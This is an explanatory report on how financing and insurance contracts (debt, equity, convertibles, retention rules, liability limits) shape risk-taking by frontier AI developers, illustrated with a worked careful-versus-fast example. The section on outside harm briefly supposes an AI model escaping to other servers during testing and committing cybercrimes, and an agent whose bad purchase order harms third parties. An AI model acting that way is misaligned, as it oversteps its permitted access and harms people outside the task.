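# Security design and frontier AI developers: which financing and insurance contracts limit risk-taking

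## Private information, hidden risk-taking and harm to outsiders

Security design is the branch of financial economics that studies how a firm should divide its uncertain future income among its investors. The firm issues securities, which are tradable claims on part of the future cash flow of a firm or an asset. Shares and bonds are the most familiar, but a firm can issue many other kinds, such as bonds that convert into shares or notes paid only from the rent on one set of machines.

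Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in 1958 that, without taxes or bankruptcy costs, a firm is worth the same however it finances itself. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, pointed out that this result assumes a firm's financing has no effect on its later cash flows. Without that assumption, the choice of financing can matter a great deal, because managers usually know more than their investors and can change the firm's risk once they have the money. The central idea of the field, as Sannikov states it in *Dynamic Security Design and Corporate Financing*, is therefore that insiders must keep a suitable part of the firm's risk, either to align their interests with those of outside investors or to signal that the firm's assets are good.

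Frontier AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose models, raise money and buy insurance through contracts that exist mainly to protect the people who sign them. An AI accident could do its worst damage to outsiders, and it is far from clear that a contract written to protect investors helps outsiders at all.

### Claims and their order

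Senior claims are paid first, and junior claims take the first losses. If a bank lends a developer money against its chips, and another lender agrees to wait until the bank has been repaid, the bank's loan is senior and the other loan is junior. Shareholders normally hold the residual claim, which is the right to whatever is left after all the fixed claims are paid. If a new model earns ten times what anyone forecast, the lenders still receive only their interest and the shareholders keep the rest. Fama and Jensen (1983) noted that most organisations limit the risk that most people in them bear by promising fixed payments or pay tied to some measure of performance.

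Lenders and shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, imagine a bank that lends $100 to a partnership which then faces a huge bill for buried toxic waste. The bank may lose its $100 but no more, and a shareholder in a corporation is in the same position. Similarly, an investor who put $1 million into a developer whose model crashed a power grid would lose at most $1 million, whatever the blackout cost.

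Limited liability shifts risk without eliminating it, as Jensen and Meckling observed, so others bear the rest of the loss. A bank that takes on some of the risk can charge a higher interest rate, but people who lose power in the blackout cannot charge for the risk they bear.

### What investors cannot see

Adverse selection arises before a contract is signed, when one party knows its own quality and the other fears getting the worst of what is on offer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) sets out the classic case, George Akerlof's market for used cars. Suppose a fraction λ of the cars are bad. Buyers would pay L for a bad car and H for a good one, but they cannot tell them apart, so the most they will pay for any car is the average, λL + (1 − λ)H. Owners of good cars who value them above that average keep them, so only bad cars remain for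 sale. A developer that tries to sell new shares faces the same problem if investors suspect that it has just seen alarming results in its own safety tests.

The developer can try to reassure investors by keeping part of the cash flow (its retained share) instead of selling it, an idea that Peter DeMarzo and Darrell Duffie modeled formally. Insurers can instead offer clients a choice of contracts. In the model of Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also describes, insurers offer full cover at a high premium and cheaper cover with a deductible, the part of an insured loss that the client pays. Safer clients choose the deductible, which reveals that they are lower risk.

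Moral hazard arises once the contract is in place, when one party can act unseen in ways that hurt the other. For example, a developer could cut a month of safety testing after its investors had paid, and they might never find out. The form of moral hazard that matters most for AI accidents is risk-shifting, where someone chooses a riskier plan because they keep the gains while others bear the losses. Jensen and Meckling remark that nobody will lend $100,000,000 to a firm in which the entrepreneur has invested $10,000. The entrepreneur would have a strong incentive to gamble with the loan.

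Their analysis also shows why harm to investors is easier to limit than harm to outsiders. Lenders who foresee the riskier plan pay only what the bond is worth under that plan, so the owner raises less money. This gives the owner a reason to accept loan terms that make the safer plan believable, as long as the terms cost less than the lenders' mistrust does. The terms can't rule out every risky choice unless the lenders more or less run the firm themselves, but the owner still bears the cost of the remaining risks that lenders foresee, through the bond's lower price.

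### Harm to people outside the contract

Outside harm is loss suffered by people who are neither investors in the developer nor its customers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes a similar distinction between accidents that hurt customers and accidents that hurt third parties. The first kind includes a coding agent introducing a bug that shuts down a client's main platform, and the second includes a model escaping to other servers during testing and committing serious cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

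Customers have some protection from the market, since they can pay less for a dangerous product or go elsewhere. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this for one company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms. Accidents such as toxic output or bad advice cost the firms that deploy the model. The supplier bears none of that cost directly, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because the firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model. Competition generally pushes the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the supplier may invest too little because it collects only part of the gain. Tsoy reasonably leaves catastrophic risks out of the analysis. The market does not protect outsiders in the same way, because harm to people who are not customers does not change the fee.

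AI agents can harm outsiders through ordinary transactions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that places a bad purchase order, which disrupts a vendor's order book, affects a rival's revenue and possibly endangers workers. None of them helped decide to let the agent make purchases. Economists call such a loss an externality, and they usually propose regulation before the event or legal liability after it. Liability requires someone to trace the harm to its cause, which is hard when a misleading web page, the model that followed it and the firm that gave the model spending power all contributed.

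### The judgment-proof problem

Liability also deters fully only if whoever caused the harm can pay for it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes injurers who are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could order. An injurer with $30,000 of assets treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because it loses everything either way. The threat of a lawsuit therefore deters it less than it should.

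The argument takes only a few symbols. Let x be the cost of the care that the injurer takes, h the harm from an accident, and p(x) the probability of one, which falls as x rises, though by less and less. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. Now take an injurer who is liable for any harm it causes and whose assets y are smaller than h. If it is risk-neutral, caring only about the average outcome, it minimises x + p(x)y instead. It stops adding care once another dollar's worth saves it less than a dollar in expected payments, and since it has only y to lose, it stops too early. If y is small enough, it takes no care at all. (The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where an injurer who takes proper care escapes liability altogether.)

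Besides taking too little care, a judgment-proof firm may take up an activity that it should avoid altogether. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, only because it cannot lose more than $100 million. Hansmann and Kraakman argue in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that a hazardous firm can be attractive to investors even when its net value to society is negative.

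Such a firm might not choose to buy insurance, either. If the injurer with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would not otherwise bear. A risk-averse injurer may still buy cover if its assets are large enough, but in Shavell's model, a risk-neutral injurer whose assets are less than the harm buys none.

Decent evidence suggests that firms respond to these incentives. Trout finds strong support in studies of environmental liability, including evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. One of those studies, by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, found that the number of small firms in hazardous industries grew faster than the general trend between 1967 and 1980, which Hansmann and Kraakman interpret as an attempt to avoid liability. However, Che and Spier (2005), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, mention a study of the oil industry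 in which heavier liability for spills led companies to bring more of their operations in-house. In theory, a nearly insolvent firm may also spend more on care when care costs money, since the victims would otherwise have collected that money, but Trout notes that this effect matters little for rare catastrophes.

The law does little to close the gap. According to *Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki, 2026), no generally applicable US law requires businesses to hold a minimum of capital or buy liability insurance. LoPucki argues that even the largest businesses increasingly place dangerous operations in thinly funded subsidiaries, and names AI among the technologies that could magnify the damage. Defenders of limited liability reply that examples of corporations leaving their victims unpaid are hard to find. Even if they are right, a record of ordinary accidents is weak evidence about a technology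 whose most feared accidents have not happened yet.

The problem is easiest to see in small AI companies. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes start-ups that sell automated legal help and have limited funds but potential liabilities far beyond them. Frontier developers are much richer, and how much they could pay depends on their assets and insurance. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) argues that a large enough catastrophe, or a collapse in investor confidence, would leave them insolvent too. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, so has an interest in this conclusion, but it is hard to dispute that a large enough accident would cost more than any company could pay.

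### A careful plan and a fast plan

A small example, made up for this report, shows how these incentives interact. It does not estimate the value or danger of any real developer. The developer in the example chooses between a careful plan and a fast plan. Everyone is risk-neutral and nobody discounts the future, so only average payoffs matter.

| Plan | Outcome | Chance | Value of the firm before claims | Loss to outsiders |
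|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful | Good | 0.50 | 120 | 0 |
| Careful | Poor | 0.50 | 80 | 0 |
| Fast | Success | 0.50 | 200 | 0 |
| Fast | Failure | 0.45 | 20 | 0 |
| Fast | Accident | 0.05 | 20 | 400 |

The careful plan is worth 100 on average. Before any damages, the fast plan is worth 0.50 × 200 + 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 110 on average to everyone with a financial claim on the firm. It also costs outsiders 0.05 × 400 = 20 on average, so its value to society is 90, which makes the careful plan better for society.

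What the firm wants depends on how much of the outsiders' loss it has to pay. Suppose that it has issued nothing but shares.

| Liability for the accident | Careful plan, value to shareholders | Fast plan, value to shareholders | Better for shareholders |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 100 | 110 | Fast, by 10 |
| Up to the firm's assets | 100 | 109 | Fast, by 9 |
| In full | 100 | 90 | Careful, by 10 |

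Ordinary liability barely changes the decision. After an accident the firm hands over its remaining 20, which costs the shareholders 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average. The victims recover only 20 of their 400 in losses, so outsiders still bear an average loss of 19. Full liability would reverse the choice, but someone would have to provide the other 380.

Shareholders can prefer the careful plan even if the firm could not fully compensate the victims of an accident. The fast plan has an advantage of 10 and an accident happens one time in twenty, so shareholders are indifferent between the plans when an accident costs them 200. That would be the case if the firm had another 180 in the bank that courts could seize. With any more than that, they would prefer the careful plan.

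### Why investors would not stop the fast plan

The problem remains even if investors know exactly what the developer is doing. The fast plan gives the developer and its investors 109 to share, and the careful plan gives them 100. For any division of the 100, some division of the 109 makes all of them better off. A lender may well dislike the fast plan because it often leaves the firm with only 20, but the others can compensate that lender and still gain. So the developer and its investors, as a group, have no financial reason to write a contract that prevents the fast plan.

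This depends on the fast plan being profitable for them as a group. If success were worth 170 instead of 200, the fast plan would bring them only 94 after limited liability. Investors would then want to block it for their own sake, and a contract that did so would also protect outsiders. The difficult case is when the fast plan is profitable, which is plausible for AI. According to Trout, frontier developers are in a winner-take-most race for a market that could be worth trillions of dollars.

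Financing can even leave victims worse off. In American bankruptcy law, as Hansmann and Kraakman explain, accident victims rank behind lenders who hold collateral and equally with ordinary creditors. Che and Spier illustrate this with New York taxis, whose owners borrowed heavily against their operating licences and so left little for injured pedestrians to collect. In their example, an owner borrows $300 to buy a licence that keeps its value, earns another $200, and has a one-in-ten chance of causing $1,000 of harm. If the lender ranks behind the victims, the owner expects to keep $150 and the victims expect to recover $50. If the lender ranks ahead of them, the owner expects to keep $180 and the victims expect to recover $20. The lender breaks even in both cases, so the owner's extra $30 comes from the victims.

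Senior debt can also make the owner more careful. It carries a lower interest rate, so the owner has $200 to lose in an accident rather than $167. In the example, this justifies spending $18 worth of effort to cut the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%. But the owner has no reason to stop borrowing at $300. Borrowing another $200 against the earnings and spending it would leave the victims nothing to collect and would also remove the owner's reason to take care. The AI developer could similarly take out a secured loan of 20 and pay it to its shareholders at the start. After an accident, the lender would take the developer's remaining 20, the victims would get nothing, and the joint gain from the fast plan would rise from 9 back to 10.

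The restraint has to come from somewhere else, and one possibility is the law. LoPucki would make controlling shareholders liable for what the company cannot pay. The law can also require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. In the example, a minimum slightly above 200 would be enough, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such a rule may exclude parties with few assets, including some that might have been willing to pay for the harm they could expect to cause. Direct safety regulation avoids that problem if the regulator knows what to require.

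An insurer that faces the full loss could also restrain the developer, if the law made the developer buy cover. The insurer would need to charge a risk-priced premium, which rises with the danger of the insured firm's activities. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, the premium would be nothing for the careful plan and 20 for the fast plan, leaving the developer with 100 from the careful plan and 90 from the fast one. This works only if the insurer can see which plan the developer has chosen. If it cannot, the premium is the same for both plans and the fast plan is ahead by 10 again, because insurance has removed even the small penalty of losing the firm's last 20. Shavell found more generally that compulsory insurance leads to proper care when insurers can observe care, and may reduce care when they cannot.

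Finally, the founders might accept a lower return. Under ordinary limited liability, the careful plan costs the shareholders 9 in total. A founder with a tenth of the shares would give up 0.9 of that and the other shareholders would give up 8.1, so a founder willing to accept the loss would also need enough votes to overrule the others.

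## Selling debt and keeping the rest: the DeMarzo–Duffie model

A developer may know more than investors about the value of the securities it sells, which is a problem for them even before it spends their money. In *A Liquidity-Based Model of Security Design*, DeMarzo and Duffie (1999) found that, under fairly broad conditions, a firm that knows more than the buyers should sell debt and keep the residual claim.

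DeMarzo and Duffie model adverse selection rather than risk-shifting. They fix the probability of each cash flow from the start, so nobody in the model can switch to a riskier plan. The model therefore can't be used to show that any security makes a developer more careful, but it does help explain why the people who control a firm so often hold its junior claim.

### Designing first, selling later

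The issuer owns assets that will produce an uncertain cash flow X. It would rather have money now, perhaps because it has profitable investments it cannot otherwise fund. A dollar of future cash flow is worth a dollar to investors but only δ dollars to the issuer, where δ is between 0 and 1. If the issuer could earn a return of r elsewhere, δ = 1/(1 + r), so a δ of 0.8 corresponds to a return of 25%.

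The issuer first designs a security that pays some part of X. It then receives private information about X and chooses what fraction q of the security to sell. It keeps the rest, along with any cash flow that the security does not cover. Investors see q and bid.

This order of events fits firms that register a security in advance and issue it when they need cash. DeMarzo and Duffie allow the issuer to know something at the design stage, as a drug company might know the odds that a clinical trial will succeed before it knows the result. Debt remains the best design as long as this early knowledge does not change the range of news that could still arrive. An AI developer might design a security while a model is training and sell it after running its own safety tests.

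The model requires the security to be a claim on a fixed set of assets, not on whatever the issuer buys with the proceeds. It therefore fits claims issued by a special-purpose vehicle (a separate company set up to hold assets and issue claims on them) better than a developer's ordinary shares. It applies to ordinary corporate securities only if an underwriter, usually a bank, buys the whole issue from the firm and resells it.

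### Why buyers read a large sale as bad news

Let f be the security's expected value given what the issuer knows, and let f₀ be the lowest value f could take. An issuer that sells a fraction q at a price P(q) gains q(P(q) − δf) compared with keeping everything. The issuer gives up more by selling when f is high, so issuers with good news sell less. Buyers know this and offer a lower price when q is larger.

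DeMarzo and Duffie look for an equilibrium in which buyers can infer f exactly from the amount on sale, so that P(q) = f. The issuer picks the q that maximises its gain, which requires

P + qP′ = δf.

Replacing f with P gives qP′ = −(1 − δ)P. In other words, selling 1% more of the security lowers its price by (1 − δ)%, or 0.2% when δ is 0.8. An issuer with the worst possible news has nothing to prove, so it sells everything at f₀. Together these conditions give the price and the fraction sold:

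P(q) = f₀ / q^(1−δ), and therefore q = (f₀/f)^(1/(1−δ)).

The fraction sold depends only on the ratio of f₀ to f. The formula also implies that a more patient issuer sells less. If δ is close to 1, the issuer loses almost nothing by keeping the security, so it has to keep nearly all of it to convince investors of its value.

### Shares against debt in the example

Suppose the developer has put the income from one finished model into a special-purpose vehicle, and that δ is 0.8. In the best case, its private tests found nothing wrong, and the income is 120 or 80 with equal chances, as under the careful plan, for an average of 100. In the worst case, the tests found a flaw that will drive customers away, and the income is 20 with a chance of 7.5%, 60 with a chance of 85%, and 80 or 120 with a chance of 3.75% each, for an average of 60. The developer's news can also fall anywhere between these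 two cases.

If the developer sells shares in the whole income, f₀ is 60 and, in the best case, f is 100. The exponent 1/(1 − δ) is 5, so in the best case the developer sells 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the shares and raises about 8. With the worst news, it would sell everything and raise 60. If it had the worst news but pretended to have good news by selling only 8% at the higher price, it would gain about 4 instead of 12.

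Now suppose the developer sells debt with a face value of 60, so lenders receive the first 60 of income and the developer keeps the rest. The debt is worth 60 in the best case and 57 in the worst. The developer with the best news sells 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the debt and raises about 46.

| Claim on offer | Value with worst news | Value with best news | Fraction sold with best news | Cash raised with best news |
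|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Debt, face value 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Debt, face value 60 | 57 | 60 | 77% | 46 |
| Debt, face value 80 | 58.5 | 80 | 21% | 17 |
| Shares in the whole income | 60 | 100 | 8% | 8 |

Debt works better because the developer's private news is mostly about income above 60, which lenders have no claim on. Lenders therefore lose little by knowing less than the developer, and it can sell most of the debt without much effect on the price. Each dollar raised is worth 0.2 more to the developer than the claim it gives up, so a developer with the best news gains about 9 by selling debt and less than 2 by selling shares. With the worst news, it does slightly better with shares, gaining 12 instead of 11.4.

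The developer can do better than the safest debt, however. Debt with a face value of 20 always pays in full, so the developer can sell all of it, but it raises only 20. DeMarzo and Duffie show that an issuer should keep raising the face value while the chance of income above that value is greater than δ, even with the worst news. That chance is 92.5% at a face value of 20, well above the δ of 80%, but only 7.5% at 60.

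These fractions depend on the news varying continuously. If the news could only be the best or the worst, a developer with the best news would sell 23% of the shares or 79% of the debt. It could sell more because it would only have to distinguish itself from a much worse developer, not from one that is almost as good. The comparison between debt and shares comes out the same way.

### When debt is the best design

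The proof that debt is optimal assumes that payments depend only on the cash flow and never fall when it rises. (If they fell, the issuer could profit by adding its own money to the cash flow.) The proof also assumes what DeMarzo and Duffie call a uniform worst case. This means there is one worst possible piece of news, and any other news shifts the odds towards higher cash flows within every range of outcomes.

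Given these conditions, the issuer can sell more of a debt security than of any other security with the same value under the worst news. The debt pays at least as much as the other security when the cash flow is low and no more when it is high, so better news raises its value by less. Its ratio of f₀ to f is therefore closer to 1, which lets the issuer sell more of it.

A frontier developer could easily fail the second condition. Its private information might be about risk, for example that a new model is both more capable and more dangerous than investors think. Suppose investors cannot tell whether the developer has followed the careful plan or the fast one. Before any damages, the shares are worth 100 under the careful plan and 110 under the fast plan, while debt with a face value of 60 is worth 60 under the careful plan and 40 under the fast plan. The debt is now much more sensitive than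 the shares to what the developer knows. By the same formula, a developer that followed the fast plan could sell 62% of its shares, but one that followed the careful plan could sell only 13% of its debt. The usual argument for debt is therefore weak if the developer's private information is mainly about how much risk it has taken.

Shares can also be the better choice when the uniform worst case does exist. An issuer should sell everything if it is impatient enough, or if no private news could change the probability of any set of outcomes by a factor of more than 1/δ, which is 1.25 here. In the example, though, δ would have to fall to about 0.1 before a developer with the best news raised as much from shares as from debt with a face value of 60.

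### Later models of who knows what

DeMarzo, Frankel and Jin (2020), in *Portfolio Liquidity and Security Design with Private Information*, let the issuer design its security after it learns the news. An issuer with good news then signals it by lowering the face value of its debt and selling all of that debt. In the example with two kinds of news, the developer with good news would sell debt with a face value of about 51 and raise 51, instead of selling 79% of the larger debt and raising 47.5. The lower face value does not reduce what lenders get when income is very low. A developer with bad news expects low income more often, so this signal is harder for it to copy.

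The issuer also designs debt when buyers set the terms. In *Strategic Liquidity Supply and Security Design* (Biais and Mariotti, 2003), buyers offer a schedule of prices, and a single powerful buyer may set it. The issuer now sells all of the debt whatever its private information, so the sale reveals nothing, but the issuer still keeps the junior claim. An investor who sees a founder holding the junior claim therefore can't be sure that this signals anything.

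Sometimes the investor knows more than the firm. A venture fund that has backed dozens of AI companies might forecast demand better than a start-up selling its first product. Figueroa and Inostroza, in *Optimal screening with securities*, show that the firm should offer such an investor a menu of debts, from which a more optimistic investor chooses a larger one. In their example, an asset's expected value is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and only the investor knows which. If the firm sells shares, its best plan is to ask 1.5 for the whole asset and sell nothing to a pessimist, because any offer cheap enough for a pessimist would also tempt an optimist. With δ at 0.8, this plan is worth 0.95 to the firm. A menu of debts is worth between about 0.96 and 1, and it is worth more when the investor's information predicts the cash flow more closely, so the firm may gain from dealing with a better-informed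 investor.

*The Pooling and Tranching of Securities* (DeMarzo, 2005) analyzes another choice for an issuer with many assets, whether to pool them. Selling shares in the pool hurts an informed issuer, because it can no longer sell a lot of the bad assets and little of the good ones. Pooling can benefit the issuer if it also divides the pool into tranches, claims with different priority. Losses on separate assets partly cancel out, so the senior tranche is nearly safe and buyers need not worry much about what the issuer knows. This works only if the remaining risks are not too highly correlated. A pool of loans to several AI developers might not meet this condition, since one serious accident could reduce demand for all of their products.

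### Ratings and safety evaluations

An independent rating can reverse the result. *Security Design with Ratings* (Daley, Green and Vanasco, 2020) adds a public but imperfect signal of quality that arrives after the issuer has chosen its security and before investors bid. If the rating is informative enough, the issuer sells levered equity, the claim to everything above a fixed amount, and keeps the debt-like claim below it.

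The reason is that selling a risky claim makes the issuer's proceeds depend on the rating. Suppose a claim is worth one dollar more if the issuer is good than if it is bad. A good issuer that sells it gives up δ more than a bad issuer does, but it also expects a better rating and so a higher price. After seeing the rating, buyers on average assign a higher probability of being good to a good issuer than to a bad one. If α is the difference between these probabilities, the good issuer expects to receive α more for the claim. When α is greater than δ, selling the claim is harder for a bad issuer to copy than keeping it would be. Since α depends on what buyers believed before the rating, Daley and colleagues compare its largest possible value with δ.

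The test must be very accurate. Suppose it classifies good and bad developers correctly with the same probability a. The largest value of α is then (2a − 1)². A test that is right 90% of the time gives 0.64, which is not enough when δ is 0.8; it would have to be right about 95% of the time. If δ were 0.5, about 85% would be enough.

A published, independent safety evaluation of an AI model could in principle play this role, since Daley, Green and Vanasco (2023) apply the argument to analyst reports and mandatory disclosures as well as credit ratings. But it would be hard to establish that an evaluation was 95% accurate about rare accidents. Even in the example, only one in twenty developers on the fast plan has an accident, so an evaluator that passed a dangerous developer would usually appear to have been right.

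Relevance to investors is, I think, the harder condition to meet.

A safety evaluation measures the risk of an accident, but under limited liability that risk lowers the fast plan's value of 110 by only 1 in the example. Even a perfect evaluation would therefore barely move the share price. It would move the price much more if developers were fully liable or if customers left after a poor result.

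A developer could instead make the security's payments depend on the evaluation results. DeMarzo and Duffie show that if a contract can depend on the issuer's private information, the issuer can offer a kind of warranty, a security with the same expected value whatever that information is, and sell all of it. For example, a note might pay a larger share of the income if an auditor later found that the developer's own tests had gone badly. Such a contract needs test records that a court could check.

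Better ratings can also make it harder to learn about a developer from market prices. In the model of Daley and colleagues, good issuers retain less once ratings are informative. Good and bad issuers then start to choose the same securities, so prices reveal less than they would with no rating.

### Evidence from mortgage securities

Mortgage securities offer the best test of whether retention signals quality, because researchers can follow the loans for years. Begley and Purnanandam (2016), in *Design of Financial Securities*, collected 234 deals from 2001–02 and 2005 and tracked loans in them until the end of 2011. They measured each deal's equity tranche, the most junior piece, which the sponsor did not offer to the public. They compared actual defaults with those predicted from borrowers' credit scores, loan sizes and economic conditions.

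Deals with an above-median equity tranche had a delinquency rate 1.8 percentage points lower than these factors predicted. The average rate was 28%. If sponsors had kept the equity tranche only because they could not sell it, larger tranches should have come with worse loans. The size of the middle tranche did not predict defaults.

The pattern was concentrated in deals where sponsors probably knew most, those with many loans for which nobody had verified the borrower's income and assets. It was also stronger when the sponsor had made many of the loans itself. At a given credit rating, investors paid more for the tranches on sale when the equity tranche was larger. The literature review *Agency Conflicts and Residential Mortgage Securitization* (2017) also reports that investors demanded larger equity tranches or higher yields for loans with little documentation.

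This is decent evidence for signalling, but the effect is modest. The average equity tranche was only 1.25% of a deal, and Begley and Purnanandam could not observe how long sponsors kept it. They argue that even a temporary holding ties up capital, and that the likely later buyers, such as hedge funds, were hard to fool. A signal can rank deals correctly even if none of them is safe, and more than a quarter of the average deal, by value, still became delinquent.

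### The 5% rule and the incentives of the junior holder

After the financial crisis, the SEC (2014) and five other US agencies adopted a rule that generally requires the sponsor of an asset-backed security to keep at least 5% of the credit risk, with an exemption for home loans that meet certain standards. According to the legal news site JD Supra, a sponsor can keep 5% of every class of security (vertical retention), a first-loss piece worth 5% of the whole deal (horizontal retention), or a mixture.

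A compulsory minimum can weaken the signal. Flynn, Ghent and colleagues (2020), in *Informational Efficiency in Securitization after Dodd-Frank*, found that the 5% retention requirement was binding for commercial mortgage securities, so sponsors could no longer signal quality by how much they kept. They could still signal it by the form of retention they chose, and investors accepted lower yields on deals where the sponsor kept only the first-loss piece.

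The rule seems to have improved the loans. Furfine (2020) found that sponsors of commercial mortgage deals kept roughly three times as much risk as before, and that the loans were less likely to run into trouble but more expensive for borrowers. *The Impact of Skin in the Game on Bank Behavior* compares loans that the same lender securitised at the same time, some with retention and some without, and also finds less moral hazard in those with retention.

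However, a sponsor that keeps the junior claim has reason to protect that claim in particular. *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?* (2025) examines a market worth more than $100 billion in securities backed by commercial property loans, where sponsors keep all of the junior tranches, far more than the law requires. Sponsors often buy troubled loans back at full value, which keeps the losses out of the deal. Sponsors that also service the loans manage troubled ones in ways that make the deal less likely to fail certain tests. Failing those tests would divert cash from the sponsor to senior investors. Senior investors benefit from the buybacks as long as sponsors can afford them, but the reported performance may make the deals look safer than they are.

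The problem is worse for an AI developer. A mortgage sponsor has already made its loans when it sells securities on them, but a developer keeps choosing how much risk to take after the sale. The junior claim gains most from added risk. In the running example, a first-loss piece worth 5 under the careful plan would be worth 45 under the fast plan, before any damages, while a 5% slice of every claim would rise only from 5 to 5.5.

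## Debt, shares and convertible bonds when the borrower chooses the risk

The shareholders of an indebted firm hold a junior claim, so they have the same reason to add risk once the lenders have paid.

### How debt rewards the fast plan

Suppose that the developer in the running example owes its lenders 80. Under the careful plan the firm is always worth at least 80, so the lenders get 80 and the shareholders get 20 on average. Under the fast plan, shareholders get 120 if it succeeds and nothing if it doesn't, for an average of 60. The lenders get either 80 or 20, for an average of 50. Shareholders therefore gain 40 by switching to the fast plan. Only 10 of this comes from the higher value of the firm, and the other 30 comes from the lenders. (These figures ignore damages, as if the lenders' collateral gave them first claim on the 20 that is left after an accident.)

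Jensen and Meckling compared the shareholders of an indebted firm to the holders of a call option, the right to buy something later at a fixed price. The developer's shareholders can, in effect, buy the firm from its lenders for 80. Like other options, theirs is worth more when the firm's future value is more uncertain, because they gain if the value is high and can walk away if it is low.

Shareholders may even prefer a plan that makes the firm less valuable. If success is worth 170 instead of 200, the fast plan is worth 95 on average, 5 less than the careful plan. A developer without debt would reject it, but if the developer owes 80, its shareholders still prefer the fast plan because they get 45 on average instead of 20.

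Lenders who foresee the fast plan will pay only 50 for the debt. The original owner then has 50 in cash and shares worth 45, a total of 95, compared with 100 if lenders could rely on the careful plan. Jensen and Meckling call the missing 5 an agency cost. If success is worth 200, however, the owner's total is 110 even though lenders foresee the fast plan, so the owner has no such cost to avoid.

A small debt does little harm. Suppose success is worth 170 and the developer owes an amount D between 20 and 80. The careful plan is then worth 100 − D to shareholders and the fast plan ½(170 − D), so they prefer the careful plan only if D is below 30.

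A developer that needs 80 could instead sell 80% of its shares. The remaining 20% would be worth 20 under the careful plan and 19 under the fast one, so the developer would choose the careful plan. Ordinary shares prevent risk-shifting between the founders and the investors because each group receives a fixed fraction of the company's value whether the plan succeeds or fails. They don't protect outsiders if success is worth 200, because the founders' 20% is then worth 22 under the fast plan, and the developer would choose it over the careful one.

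### What loan covenants can prevent

Lenders can also protect themselves with covenants, which are promises in a loan contract that restrict what the borrower does. Jensen and Meckling describe common covenants that limit dividends and further borrowing, or require the firm to maintain its working capital. None of these concerns safety directly, but they could help accident victims by keeping assets in the firm, as long as the lenders did not have first claim on those assets.

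A covenant could also restrict the choice of plan, perhaps by requiring an outside audit before the developer releases a new model. Jensen and Meckling show why an owner might agree to such a covenant voluntarily. If success is worth 170, the lenders' mistrust costs the owner 5. If the developer could spend 3 to prove that it was following the careful plan, the owner would end up with 97 instead of 95. If the lenders could check for themselves at a cost of 2, they would pay 78 for the debt, and the owner would end up with 98. The owner would therefore prefer to have the lenders check.

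If success is worth 200, the same covenant would cost the owner at least 10, so the owner would not offer it. Lenders who already had such a covenant could profit by giving it up. The developer might offer to pay them another 70 if the fast plan succeeded, in return for dropping the audit. The lenders would then expect 85 instead of 80 and the shareholders 25 instead of 20, but outsiders would have no say in the deal.

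A lender owed 80 has nothing to gain from the fast plan, so giving lenders more control might limit risk-taking. However, Jensen and Meckling warn that lenders with enough power would push the firm towards projects that are too safe, which could also reduce its total value. Investors would bear that cost, but the added caution could benefit outsiders as long as nobody could pay the lenders to allow more risk.

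Debt can also discourage spending on safety. Stewart Myers pointed out that shareholders may reject a profitable investment if most of the benefit would go to lenders, a problem known as debt overhang. Suppose a developer on the fast plan could ask its shareholders for 5 to pay for backup systems, which would leave the firm worth 40 instead of 20 if the plan failed. The systems would add 10 to the firm's value on average, but the shareholders would refuse to pay because all of that gain would go to the lenders, who are owed 80.

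### The case for debt when effort matters

Theorists who focus on effort view debt much more favourably. Innes (1990), in *Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices*, studies an entrepreneur who can improve a project's prospects by working harder, at a personal cost that investors cannot observe. Debt is the best contract in this model because the entrepreneur keeps every extra dollar once the lenders have been repaid.

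Suppose a founder on the careful plan could raise the chance of the good outcome from 50% to 60% by doing extra work that is as unpleasant as losing 3. The extra work adds 4 to the firm's average value. A founder who owes 80 keeps all 4 and does the work, but one who raised the same 80 by selling 80% of the shares would keep only 0.8 and would not do it.

Innes assumes that the entrepreneur is risk-neutral and has limited liability. Innes also assumes, as DeMarzo and Duffie do, that investors never receive less when the firm earns more. Without this last condition, the best contract would give investors all the earnings when earnings are below some cutoff and nothing when they are above it. Risk-neutrality matters too, because debt leaves most of the risk with the entrepreneur, and a cautious founder with most of their wealth in the company might prefer to sell shares.

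An AI developer is most likely to violate a different assumption, the monotone likelihood ratio property, under which a better result is always stronger evidence of hard work. In the running example, switching to the fast plan makes both 200 and 20 more likely, so an extremely good result is evidence that the developer gambled. Innes's argument supports debt for a developer that can choose only how hard to work, but it gives little guidance on one that can also skip safety tests.

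### Convertible bonds

A convertible bond gives its holder the right to exchange it for shares. A firm can get much the same effect by issuing ordinary debt together with warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a fixed price. Richard Green argued in 1984 that either arrangement can reduce risk-shifting. *Convertible Debt and Shareholder Incentives* (Dorion, François and colleagues, 2014) explains that existing shareholders have less to gain from a gamble if they must share the gains from a large success with the bondholders.

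Suppose the lenders, who are owed 80, can convert their debt into two-thirds of the firm. Under the careful plan, two-thirds of the firm is worth at most 80, so converting gains them nothing and shareholders still get 20 on average. If the fast plan succeeds, the lenders convert and receive 133, which leaves 67 for the original shareholders. The fast plan is then worth about 33 to shareholders on average, and their gain from choosing it over the careful plan falls from 40 to about 13.

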